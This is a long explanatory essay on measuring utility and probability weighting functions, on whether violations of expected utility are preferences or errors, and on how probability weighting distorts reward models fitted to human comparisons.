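Once an investigator knows the utilities of a sequence of outcomes, standard gambles can measure the probability weighting function w. *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui 2000) first uses the trade-off method to find such a sequence. It then compares each middle outcome, received for certain, with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the agent is indifferent between the outcome with utility ¼ and this gamble, then w(p) = ¼, and likewise for the other outcomes.

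The person in the example would choose p = 0.18 for $163, 0.645 for $241 and 0.93 for $334. An expected-utility maximiser would give 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for the corresponding sums in their own sequence. So once the investigator knows the utilities, they can learn about w from the same questions that bias a utility measurement. They can plot the points without assuming a formula for either function.

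Abdellaoui measured utility and probability weighting functions for individual participants, with separate questions about gains and losses. Utility was concave for gains and convex for losses. Participants overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, which gave the weighting functions the usual inverse-S shape. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function*, found the same shape in medical decisions, although the weights were generally higher than in studies with money.

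It is also possible to skip the utilities. In his later article on rank-dependent utility, Abdellaoui keeps three outcomes fixed and trades off probabilities instead. Let one lottery give at least the middle outcome with probability a and the best with probability q₁, and let another have b and q₀ in their place, where b is larger than a. If the person finds them equally good, then

[u₃ − u₂]·[w(q₁) − w(q₀)] = [u₂ − u₁]·[w(b) − w(a)].

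Repeating the question with q₁ in place of q₀ gives a q₂ whose weight is higher by the same amount again. The outcomes can be health states, cars or houses, because nobody has to name an outcome halfway between two others. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) developed another method, which finds probabilities whose weights lie midway between two known weights. It also works when probabilities are unknown, so comparing those weights with the weights for known probabilities can measure attitudes to ambiguity.

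### Correcting the answers

Hospitals and health agencies may not have time for long sequences of questions. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose asking the usual questions and using published estimates to correct the answers for probability weighting and loss aversion.

Weighting alone cannot explain why the standard gamble tends to give higher utilities than certainty equivalents do. A rank-dependent person who is indifferent at p = 0.9 would also state the original outcome as the certainty equivalent of that gamble. The explanation that Bleichrodt and his co-authors favour is that people take whatever stays fixed as their reference point. In the standard gamble the illness stays fixed, so full health looks like a gain and death like a loss. Writing u for the utility of living with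 the illness, the patient is indifferent when

w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u, and so u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)],

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates are γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25.

| Stated p | Corrected for weighting | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
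| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. This is good evidence for their explanation of the methods' errors, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Comparison with the trade-off method is a stricter test, because its utilities don't depend on the estimates used in the correction. Wakker and Deneffe asked some participants standard-gamble questions about outcomes from the participants' own trade-off sequences, and the full correction can be applied to the average answers.

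| Trade-off utility | Years of life: stated p | Years of life: corrected | Money: stated p | Money: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The correction roughly halves the average error for years of life but doubles it for money. One set of estimates evidently does not suit both kinds of outcome, although the answers were hypothetical and correcting averages is cruder than correcting each person's answers.

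These answers also give reason for caution about Abdellaoui's second step. If we treat the answers about life as measurements of w, a 54 per cent chance has a weight of only 0.25, when the standard figure is about 0.44. If participants saw the shorter life as a loss, part of what looks like probability weighting is loss aversion. Wakker and Deneffe suggest another cause, that people attend more to probabilities when they have to answer with a probability. The same kind of effect may lead sellers to overprice bets with large prizes.

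Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, tested the corrections more widely. They had 65 economics students in Murcia value two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Prospect theory fitted the answers better than expected utility when one option was certain, but no better when both were risky, as in the method of lottery equivalents. They suggest that their participants overweighted small chances less than people usually do. For such people, the lottery-equivalent error of 0.21 in the earlier example would be much smaller, and correcting with the standard weights could make the measurements worse.

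### What a chain of questions costs

The trade-off method avoids borrowed estimates, but each answer becomes part of the next question, so mistakes carry over. If the errors are independent and of similar size, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth outcome to be about three times that in the first. If the person in the coin-toss example says $173 instead of $163 and makes no further mistakes, the fourth outcome becomes $458 instead of $442. The first step is too long, but the later steps are still equal in utility. However, an investigator who then measures w would record a weight of 0.25 for a chance whose true weight is 0.28.

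A chain can also run out of outcomes. Wakker and Deneffe excluded four people from the experiment on years of life because no lifespan was long enough to serve as their last answer. Of the 81 people they asked in the two experiments, 16 added the same amount each time. Their utility may have been linear, or they may have used an easy rule. Repeating the questions with different reference outcomes provides a check, since the answers should form the same sequence.

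Paying for the answers creates a worse problem, because a high early answer improves the later lotteries. For example, a risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser might face only the first two coin-toss questions, each equally likely to be the one that counts. The investigator draws X uniformly between $100 and $300 and accepts only answers in that range. If X is at least the person's answer, they get the toss that pays X or $16. Otherwise, they get the other toss.

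This person satisfies every axiom of expected utility but still has a reason to lie. The honest first answer is $120, and answering both questions honestly earns $109 on average. If the person says $300, they always get the poorer toss when the first question counts, which pays $68 on average. But the second question then includes a toss that pays $300 or $36, or $168 on average. Lying therefore earns $118 on average across the two questions, and no other permitted first answer earns more.

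People can exploit this only if they notice that their answers are reused as prizes in later questions. Wakker and Deneffe's participants had no incentive to exploit it because their choices were hypothetical, but they also had no financial reason to think hard. An investigator who wants to pay participants can use Healy's fixed list of questions, as in other adaptive experiments.

The method is associated with rank-dependent utility but needs weaker assumptions. The proof works for any theory that multiplies each of the two utilities by a weight that stays constant from question to question. Under rank-dependent utility, the weights are constant only if the reference outcomes lie outside the range being measured. If the sequence had started at $20, below the reference sum of $36, heads would have given the worse outcome in some tosses and the better one in others.

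Measurements of w rely more heavily on the theory. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility did well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40 per cent of participants. Their data were inconsistent with prospect theory's probability weighting and fitted a direct preference for certainty better. The trade-off method could still measure utility for risky outcomes in people with this preference, because it never offers a sure outcome. But Abdellaoui's second step always offers one, so the preference for certainty would show up in the measured w.

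### Fitting formulas and choosing questions by computer

The usual alternative is to collect many separate answers, assume formulas for u and w, and find the parameters that fit best. No answer affects a later question, so errors tend to average out instead of accumulating. If u is a power of money, for instance, the investigator only has to estimate the exponent to determine u. *A Parametric Analysis of Prospect Theory's Functionals for the General Population* (2009) fitted formulas to answers from a representative sample of 1,935 people, but used chained trade-off questions to measure utility. It found less curvature in utility than classical measurements based on expected utility, as one would expect if those measurements include the effect of probability weighting in their estimates of curvature.

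An error in one formula can distort the estimate of the other. If the formula for w is too low near certainty, for example, the error will be offset by a distortion in the fitted utility function. Estimates of loss aversion also depend on what people regard as a loss. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports that the vast majority of participants evaluated net amounts, subtracting losses from the money the experimenters had given them. A correction for loss aversion with λ = 2.25 would be wrong for people who do that.

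A recent method falls between using fixed formulas and using none. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) want to find how much capital would make a financial risk acceptable to someone whose preferences, modeled with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), are only partly known. They approximate the value function and the weighting functions with connected straight line segments, and keep every combination that agrees with the answers so far. A computer then chooses a next question that should rule out a large part of the remaining combinations.

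Suppose an investigator knows that a person's utility is linear and that w(½) is between 0.3 and 0.5. Asking the person to choose between $40 and an even chance of $100 cuts that range in half. When the utilities are also unknown, an answer typically constrains a product of unknowns, such as w(½)·u(100), which makes it much harder to find the next question. Zhang and colleagues designed four types of question whose answers give linear constraints, which avoids this problem. When the questions stop, they calculate the capital required under the least favourable functions that remain, instead of picking a single best estimate.

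The method assumes from the start that the value function is S-shaped and the weighting functions are inverse-S-shaped, and it was tested on simulated answers. Those tests measure how quickly the questions narrow down the possible functions for someone who fits the theory. Real participants would sometimes answer carelessly, and if the computer treats every answer as correct, one careless answer can permanently rule out the person's true functions.

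## Are violations of expected utility preferences to respect or mistakes to correct?

An analyst who corrects a patient's answers for probability weighting still has to decide what to recommend. The patient whose illness has a utility of 0.71 would refuse an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success. If the weighting is a mistake, the analyst should recommend the operation anyway. If the weighting is part of what the patient values, the patient is right to refuse. The patient would give the same answers in both cases, so the answers alone cannot settle the question. (Developers who fit reward models to human choices face the same decision.)

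### Can a trader exploit the Allais choices?

The best-known argument that violations are errors is that they make a person exploitable. The person in the earlier Allais example values $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 1.3, has the standard weights, and satisfies reduction. Suppose they hold a ticket that works in two stages. A first draw leaves them with nothing 89 per cent of the time, and otherwise they receive $1 million. A trader can then run a money pump:

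1. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace the million with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, for a small fee. This turns lottery C into lottery D, which is worth 0.242 to the person instead of 0.195, so they pay.
2. If they survive the draw, the trader offers to change the prize back for another small fee. The million is now worth 1 and the chance of $5 million only 0.94, so they pay again.

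They end up with the ticket they started with, minus the fees. An expected-utility maximiser who wants the $5 million ticket before the draw still wants it afterwards, so can't lose money this way.

But the money pump works only on someone who doesn't anticipate the second offer. A person who looks ahead knows they would switch back, so they refuse the first trade and lose nothing. Their position is still awkward, because they would pay someone to stop them from switching later.

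The pump also assumes that the person reduces compound lotteries. Someone who satisfies compound independence instead of reduction wants the million both before and after the draw, so the pump doesn't work on them. But they may pay for a change that leaves every probability the same. The person who valued a 25 per cent chance of $100 at $29 in one draw and at $18 in two coin tosses would pay up to $11 to replace the tosses with a single draw. This looks like a mistake, unless the person dislikes the suspense.

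In 1989 the economist Mark Machina challenged a third assumption, that people should ignore a risk once it is past. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the treat. After the toss, the loser could point out that their mother prefers a toss to giving the winner the treat, and ask for another toss. The mother refuses because the loser has already had a fair chance. Someone who thinks this way about the ticket still compares C with D after surviving the draw, so they keep the chance of $5 million and never pay the second fee.

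Critics find it strange that a past risk should matter. Imagine two people with identical utilities and weights, each choosing between the million and the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. One has just survived the draw, and the other never faced it. On Machina's view the first should take the chance and the second should take the million, although their prospects are the same. A defender can answer that preferences often depend on the past, as an appetite for dinner depends on lunch. But lunch affects appetite by leaving someone full, and a risk that did no harm may have no lasting effect. Machina's view also makes elicitation harder, because the elicitor has to know which earlier risks the person still takes into account.

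The money pump therefore shows that people who reduce compound lotteries to simple ones, ignore past risks and don't plan ahead can be made to lose money, but not that their Allais choices are the cause.

### Can probability weighting be part of what someone values?

According to a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, one can respond to the Allais paradox by rejecting expected utility, calling the choices irrational, or redescribing the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak rejects expected utility. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, uses the rank-dependent formula but treats w as part of how a person pursues their goals. Someone with w(p) = p² who values an even chance of $10 at $2.50 knows that the coin is fair but cares more about improving the worst case than about improving the best one.

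With w(p) = p², such a person makes the Allais choices whenever $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million, a much wider range than with the standard weights. Buchak's defence seems most natural for people who are consistently cautious like this. A settled attitude is harder to see in Tversky and Kahneman's median student, who undervalued likely prizes but overvalued unlikely ones.

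In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to two philosophers who hold that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility can capture the preferences she describes. One way is to say that winning nothing is worse in lottery B, where the person has given up a certain million, than in lottery D. That might rescue the theory, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because if every lottery has its own kind of "nothing", the investigator can't use answers about one lottery to predict choices between others.

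Rachael Briggs objects that people who follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory lose a valuable way of simplifying decisions. An expected-utility maximiser can solve one part of a problem without thinking about the rest, while someone who follows Buchak's theory may need to consider the whole problem. Buchak maintains that neither argument succeeds.

How many gambles a person evaluates together greatly affects how much they value each one. If the person with w(p) = p² treats a hundred even chances of $10 as one gamble, the total will probably be close to $500, and they value it at about $472. That is $4.72 a bet, compared with $2.50 for a bet considered alone. So someone who considers a lifetime of small risks together will behave almost like an expected-utility maximiser, even if their weights look extreme in a single choice.

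Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that Buchak's theory has trouble with the choices it is supposed to explain. The theory applies only to outcomes that leave no uncertainty about how good they are, but a sum of money is itself a gamble, because a life with $1 million can go well or badly. Suppose that the value of a life is normally distributed around 0, 1 or 1.3, depending on the prize, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The person with w(p) = p² now prefers B to A (0.837 against 0.831) and C to D, the reverse of the usual pattern, because even the sure million now carries risk. Buchak offered two answers in *Replies to Commentators*, and Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both.

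These arguments allow a rational person to weight probabilities, but they can't show that the people who do so in experiments have such reasons.

### Do people take their choices back?

Savage himself made the Allais choices when he first saw the problem. He then rewrote the lotteries as a hundred numbered tickets, noticed that A and B share 89 of them, and changed his mind. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, it would be reasonable to treat their violations as mistakes.

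In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first saw six axioms, presented as rules with coloured circles in place of lotteries, and decided whether each rule should make choices for them. They also saw the opposite of each rule, to check whether they would accept any rule they were shown. Next, they chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or change nothing.

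In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment on six axioms, when people's lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. But the results were less favourable to independence. Although 83 per cent of participants accepted the independence rule and only 14 per cent accepted its opposite, three quarters of those who accepted the rule then violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people.

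| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Left both | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Online participants were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Those who did well on a test of careful reasoning did not favour the axiom more than others did. When their choices conflicted with the rule, they changed their choices in 27 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 30 per cent. People with below-average scores changed their choices in 36 per cent and dropped the rule in 17 per cent.

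In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) re-analysed the data separately for each axiom. People revised towards the axiom more often than towards its opposite for only two of the six axioms, and independence was not one of them. The laboratory data included only 29 conflicts involving the opposite of independence, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's arguments for it. Slovic and Tversky had found the same in 1974.

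The order of events might matter. As *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains, Nielsen and Rehbeck introduce the axioms in the abstract before people choose, while Humphrey and Kruse confront participants directly. Neither method has produced anything like a general return to independence. But many people keep both the rule and the conflicting choices, so they haven't clearly rejected the rule either.

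### Could the violations be noise?

Random errors can produce what looks like a violation even if everyone satisfies expected utility. Suppose that people prefer $5 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $7, but errors disturb their judgement, so that only 84 per cent take the $5. Dividing both chances of winning by four gives a choice between a 25 per cent chance of $5 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. The difference in expected utility is then only a quarter as large, while the errors may be as large as before. If the errors follow a bell curve, the share of safer choices falls to 60 per cent. An experimenter would see a common-ratio effect, although nobody has the preferences that normally explain it. (When Calford and Chakraborty's participants knew that their answer counted, the share fell only from 84 to 75 per cent.)

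McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. In such a test, people state the sum that would make two options equally good, once in the original problem and once with the smaller probabilities. Under expected utility the two sums should match, and errors that are as likely to raise a sum as to lower it average out. In an online experiment with 900 people, they found no systematic common-ratio preference.

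*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that valuation tests are themselves biased and have no predictive power under standard expected-utility assumptions. Whoever is right about the test, the original team has not returned to expected utility. Their *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026) examines many combinations of prizes and probabilities, finds regularities that fit neither expected utility nor its leading rivals, and proposes a new model based on the appeal of a gamble's "upside potential".

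### Do the same distortions appear without risk?

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared how people value lotteries and riskless counterparts he calls mirrors. The blog Data Colada gives the example of a 10 per cent chance of $25, whose mirror pays 10 per cent of $25 for certain. The mirror is worth exactly $2.50, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Yet participants valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, with apparent probability weighting and loss aversion in both. People who showed these patterns strongly for mirrors also tended to show them for lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference is a response to complexity.

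Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the article, attribute the result to confusion. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and their answers produced the match between lotteries and mirrors. They also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the pattern among the remaining quarter disappears in the median but survives in the average, and argues that the median describes these answers poorly. In a shorter reply to the blog, he adds that he was not rejecting prospect theory. The theory describes behaviour, and economists have long been unsure what exactly it describes.

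*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, with about 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people. In the basic task, people chose between a sure sum and a chance p of winning $30. The sure sum was $1 more than the gamble's average payout half the time and $1 less the other half, so anyone who always chose the higher average would take the sure sum in 50 per cent of cases. In the riskless version, the second option paid p × $30 for certain.

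| Version of the experiment | Took the sure sum, risky task | Took the plain sum, riskless task |
|---|---|---|
| People described the options after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| People described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Display similar to Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same display, with reminders that there is no risk | 76% | 53% |

Reminding people that a riskless task was riskless brought the share choosing the sure sum in those tasks close to 50 per cent, but left people just as cautious about real lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people make similar choices in the two kinds of task mainly because they mistake riskless tasks for risky ones. Oprea had suggested that comprehension errors identify inattentive people who take shortcuts in every task, which would mean that attentive people should be less cautious about lotteries. But with a display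 similar to Oprea's, people who answered every comprehension question correctly took the sure sum in 81 per cent of risky tasks and 49 per cent of riskless ones.

This considerably weakens the inference from choices in mirrors to mistakes in lottery choices, but it doesn't show that the lottery choices are sound. Bernheim and colleagues studied risk aversion and the common-ratio effect, whereas Oprea's claims extend to probability weighting and loss aversion. Their check on whether people understood the options also missed about a quarter of the wrong answers in riskless tasks.

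### Are people unsure what a gamble is worth to them?

Someone can understand a gamble and still not know what it is worth to them. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how unsure they were about which decision was best for them. The less certain people were, the less their decisions responded to probabilities and the closer they were to some intermediate value. The same happened when Enke and Graeber increased uncertainty by making the problems more complex.

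Such drifting can look almost exactly like the standard weights. If a person moves each probability 35 per cent of the way towards 0.35, chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.19, 0.45 and 0.71. The standard weights are 0.19, 0.42 and 0.71, so an investigator who fits a weighting function would hardly notice the difference. But this person doesn't want to treat a 90 per cent chance as if it were 71 per cent, and would presumably welcome help with the valuation.

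One way to separate mistakes from preferences is to ask people how confident they are in each choice and discard the choices they doubt. When Bernheim and colleagues did this, the common-ratio effect became stronger. Among choices with confidence below 50 out of 100, the effect reversed. If low confidence is the sign of a mistake, these results suggest that the people who obey expected utility are the ones making it.

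This seems to be because people understand the question differently. In a follow-up with 600 people, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants why they had not been fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a poor decision, such as a careless shortcut, were top-rated for only 22 per cent. This doesn't refute the link that Enke and Graeber found between uncertainty and weighting, but it makes low confidence a poor reason for overruling someone.

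### Does rank matter at all?

Buchak's defence and most correction methods assume that people weight outcomes by rank. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested this directly. Consider a lottery that pays X with probability 0.6, $24 with probability 0.3 and $18 with probability 0.1. If the $24 prize rises by $1, the $18 prize can fall by some amount before the person is worse off. With linear utility and the standard weights, that amount is 83 cents if X is $30, because $24 is the middle prize, and $1.10 if X is $20, because $24 is the best prize. If rank doesn't matter, the two amounts are the same.

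Bernheim and Sprenger found no sign that an outcome's rank affects its weight. In an earlier version of their paper, *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, the relative weights changed by at most 3 per cent, while cumulative prospect theory predicted changes of 20 to 40 per cent for the same people. But participants also didn't make the absurd choices that original prospect theory predicts, such as valuing a lottery ticket above its largest prize. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with many different outcomes.

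Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, object that the experiment captured rules of thumb instead of preferences. For example, someone who ignores X because it appears on both sides of the comparison will give the same answer whatever X is. They say researchers had already run such tests with procedures that avoid this problem. *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022) examines the result under alternative procedures, but Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, disputes the findings and their novelty.

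The dispute over whether rank matters is less important for simple gambles than for complicated ones. A chance p of one prize, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)·u(prize) under either theory, so an investigator can correct an answer about such a gamble whichever theory is right. With three or more outcomes, the rank-dependent correction could increase the error. If rank proves irrelevant, Buchak's defense would also not apply to experimental participants, since she defends giving extra weight to an outcome because it is among the worst.

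### What a designer can do

An investigator who thinks that probability weighting is an error can correct the utilities for it and then apply the true probabilities. This makes most sense when there is separate evidence of a misunderstanding, such as a patient who can't say what the chances are. Bernheim and colleagues argue for a high standard of proof, because overruling a sound choice is worse than missing a mistake.

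An investigator who wants to respect how people weight probabilities can use their choices without correction, but the questions then have to closely resemble the eventual decision. A patient who faces two treatments in succession may weight the chances differently from one who hears a single overall probability, and no correction can remove that difference if it is part of what the patient values.

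Researchers can avoid assuming that violations are either preferences or mistakes by showing people where their choices conflict with rules they accepted, then asking again. Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure is a good model because it lets people change the rule as well as the choice. But it tires them. When declining a rule cost $1, so that people accepted more rules and faced more conflicts, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

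A designer can save effort by raising only the conflicts that affect the decision. For the patient whose illness has a utility of 0.71, the operation is worth having if its chance of success is above 71 per cent without the weighting, or above 90 per cent with it. The two readings therefore lead to different choices only when the chance is between 71 and 90 per cent.

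## What goes wrong when a reward model is fitted to people who weight probabilities?

A doctor can show a patient where their choices conflict and ask again, but a developer who trains an AI system on many thousands of human judgements rarely can. The developer instead has to interpret the judgements with a formula that turns them into a reward model, usually on the assumption that the judges maximise expected utility.

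### From comparisons to rewards

To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of options, such as two answers from a chatbot or two routes for a robot, and asks which is better. The model gives each option A a number r(A), its reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the rewards to the choices:

P(a judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

If A and B have equal rewards, the judges split evenly. If the rewards differ by 1, 73 per cent of judges pick the better option, and if they differ by 3, 95 per cent do. The developer chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, then trains the system to maximize its average reward.

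The formula rests on assumptions about judges' errors as well as their preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that it holds if each judge has a utility for every option, adds a random error from a Gumbel distribution to each utility, and picks the option with the higher total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call this formula the binary logit model.

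### Finished outcomes and uncertain plans

Suppose a delivery can end in three ways: the parcel arrives today, arrives tomorrow or gets lost. The judges' utilities for these outcomes are 1, 0.71 and 0. If they compare two finished deliveries, both outcomes are certain, so the weighting function w does not affect their choice.

The reward model can still get the scale wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of judges pick delivery today over delivery tomorrow, and 89 per cent pick delivery tomorrow over a lost parcel. The reward gaps are the logarithms of the odds, 0.85 and 2.09, so delivery tomorrow lies 71 per cent of the way from a lost parcel to delivery today, which is correct. But hardly anyone prefers a lost parcel. If 99 per cent pick delivery tomorrow over a lost parcel, the second gap becomes 4.60 and delivery tomorrow moves up to 84 per cent, although the judges value it no more than before.

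Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the scale depends on the errors in this way. Error-free comparisons of finished outcomes reveal little more than a ranking, while errors that follow the formula also reveal how much better one outcome is than another. A ranking is enough for a robot that controls exactly what happens, but not for one that must decide whether to risk losing a parcel in order to deliver it today.

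A developer can ask about such risks directly by having judges compare plans with uncertain results. To use the answers, the developer must assign each plan a value, usually its expected reward, p₁r(x₁) + p₂r(x₂) + …, summed over the possible outcomes. This assumes that the judges value gambles by expected utility, an assumption that isn't needed when they compare finished outcomes.

### A choice that suits nobody

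Suppose judges value a delivery today at 1, a lost parcel at 0 and a delivery tomorrow at 0.71. Under the standard weights, w(0.9) is 0.71, so they are indifferent between a delivery tomorrow and a 90 per cent chance of a delivery today with the parcel otherwise lost. A learner that assumes expected reward infers that they value a delivery tomorrow at 0.90, and more answers to the same question only increase its confidence in that wrong value.

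Now suppose a storm leaves the robot with two poor plans. One gives a 45 per cent chance of delivery tomorrow, and the other gives a 35 per cent chance of delivery today. If a plan fails, the parcel is lost.

| Basis for the valuation | 45% chance of tomorrow | 35% chance of today | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards | 0.405 | 0.350 | Tomorrow |
| Judges' utilities and decision weights | 0.281 | 0.345 | Today |
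| Judges' utilities and the true probabilities | 0.320 | 0.350 | Today |

The robot picks the plan that the judges would reject. An analyst who regards the weighting as a mistake, and therefore uses the true probabilities, would reject it too. The learned rewards are wrong here whether probability weighting is an error or a preference, so the developer doesn't have to decide which it is. The same happens whenever the chance of delivery today is between 32 and 40.5 per cent.

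Adding comparisons between two risky plans would not reliably cancel the error. Like lottery equivalents, these questions can push the inferred value too low, here to about 0.52 if one plan is a 45 per cent chance of tomorrow. A learner fitted to both kinds of question has to use a compromise value or model the mismatch as carelessness by the judges.

The error arises because the learner breaks each plan into outcomes and probabilities, but reward models for chatbots usually score a whole answer. If judges like a cautious answer as much as a direct one that they think is 90 per cent likely to be right, the model can correctly give the two texts equal scores. A problem arises if the developer uses those scores to decide how cautious the chatbot should be. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a cautious one 0.90, the chatbot should answer directly only when it is more than 90 per cent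 sure. Without the weighting, the threshold would be 71 per cent, as with the patient's operation, so here the developer does have to choose between the two thresholds.

### How wrong can a model of people be?

Most research on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers rewards from people's actions instead of from comparisons. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in small decision problems. When a learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than the guess it started with.

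When the learner had the right model of the bias, though, biased behaviour could be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. Probability weighting can have this effect too. Suppose a delivery tomorrow is worth either 0.6 or 0.8, and the person can have it for certain or take a 90 per cent chance of a delivery today. An expected-utility maximiser takes the chance in both cases, so the choice reveals nothing. A person with the standard weights takes it only if tomorrow is worth 0.6. (With a 75 per cent chance, the expected-utility maximiser's choice is the informative one.)

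Chan and colleagues did not test this kind of weighting. Their "prospect bias" changes the size of gains and losses but not the probabilities, and it was the only bias in their random problems that never improved on rational behaviour. Their closest bias to probability weighting, illusion of control, raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. Despite its name, it makes people act as if they had less control when n is below 1. With n = 0.61, chances of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.79 and 0.21. Unlike rank-dependent weighting, illusion of control treats good and bad outcomes alike.

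Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can lead to very inaccurate rewards. For any record of behaviour in a problem with continuous actions, they could construct an imaginary person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error. This person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the record.

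Their other theorem is more encouraging. If behaviour responds smoothly enough to rewards, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. They checked this in three grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning. They also used recordings of ten real players. In every test, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour.

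None of the simulated people had a probability weighting function. In the mazes, one kind of person underestimated the 30 per cent chance that a move would go astray. Someone with the standard weights would instead overweight that chance, giving it a weight of 0.47 if going astray is the worse outcome. The theorem is also little help when the model is far off. Suppose the judges in the delivery example choose with moderate noise, so that utility gaps are multiplied by five before they enter the Bradley-Terry formula. Given the judges' true utilities, a model that assumes expected reward predicts that 28 per cent of them will prefer tomorrow to a 90 per cent chance of today, but half of them do.

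### Guarantees that fail

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) worked out which errors a learner can tolerate without getting the rewards wrong. Their learner assumes that people choose better actions more often, following a formula like Bradley-Terry. It will learn which behaviour is best from anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. It will learn the full ranking of behaviours only if its sole mistake is about how noisy the person's choices are.

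The theorem isn't about probability weighting, but it implies that someone with the standard weights can fall outside the guarantee. Expected reward favours an 80 per cent chance of delivery today over a certain delivery tomorrow, by 0.80 to 0.71. This person values the chance at only 0.61, so they usually pick tomorrow, and the best action is not the one they choose most often.

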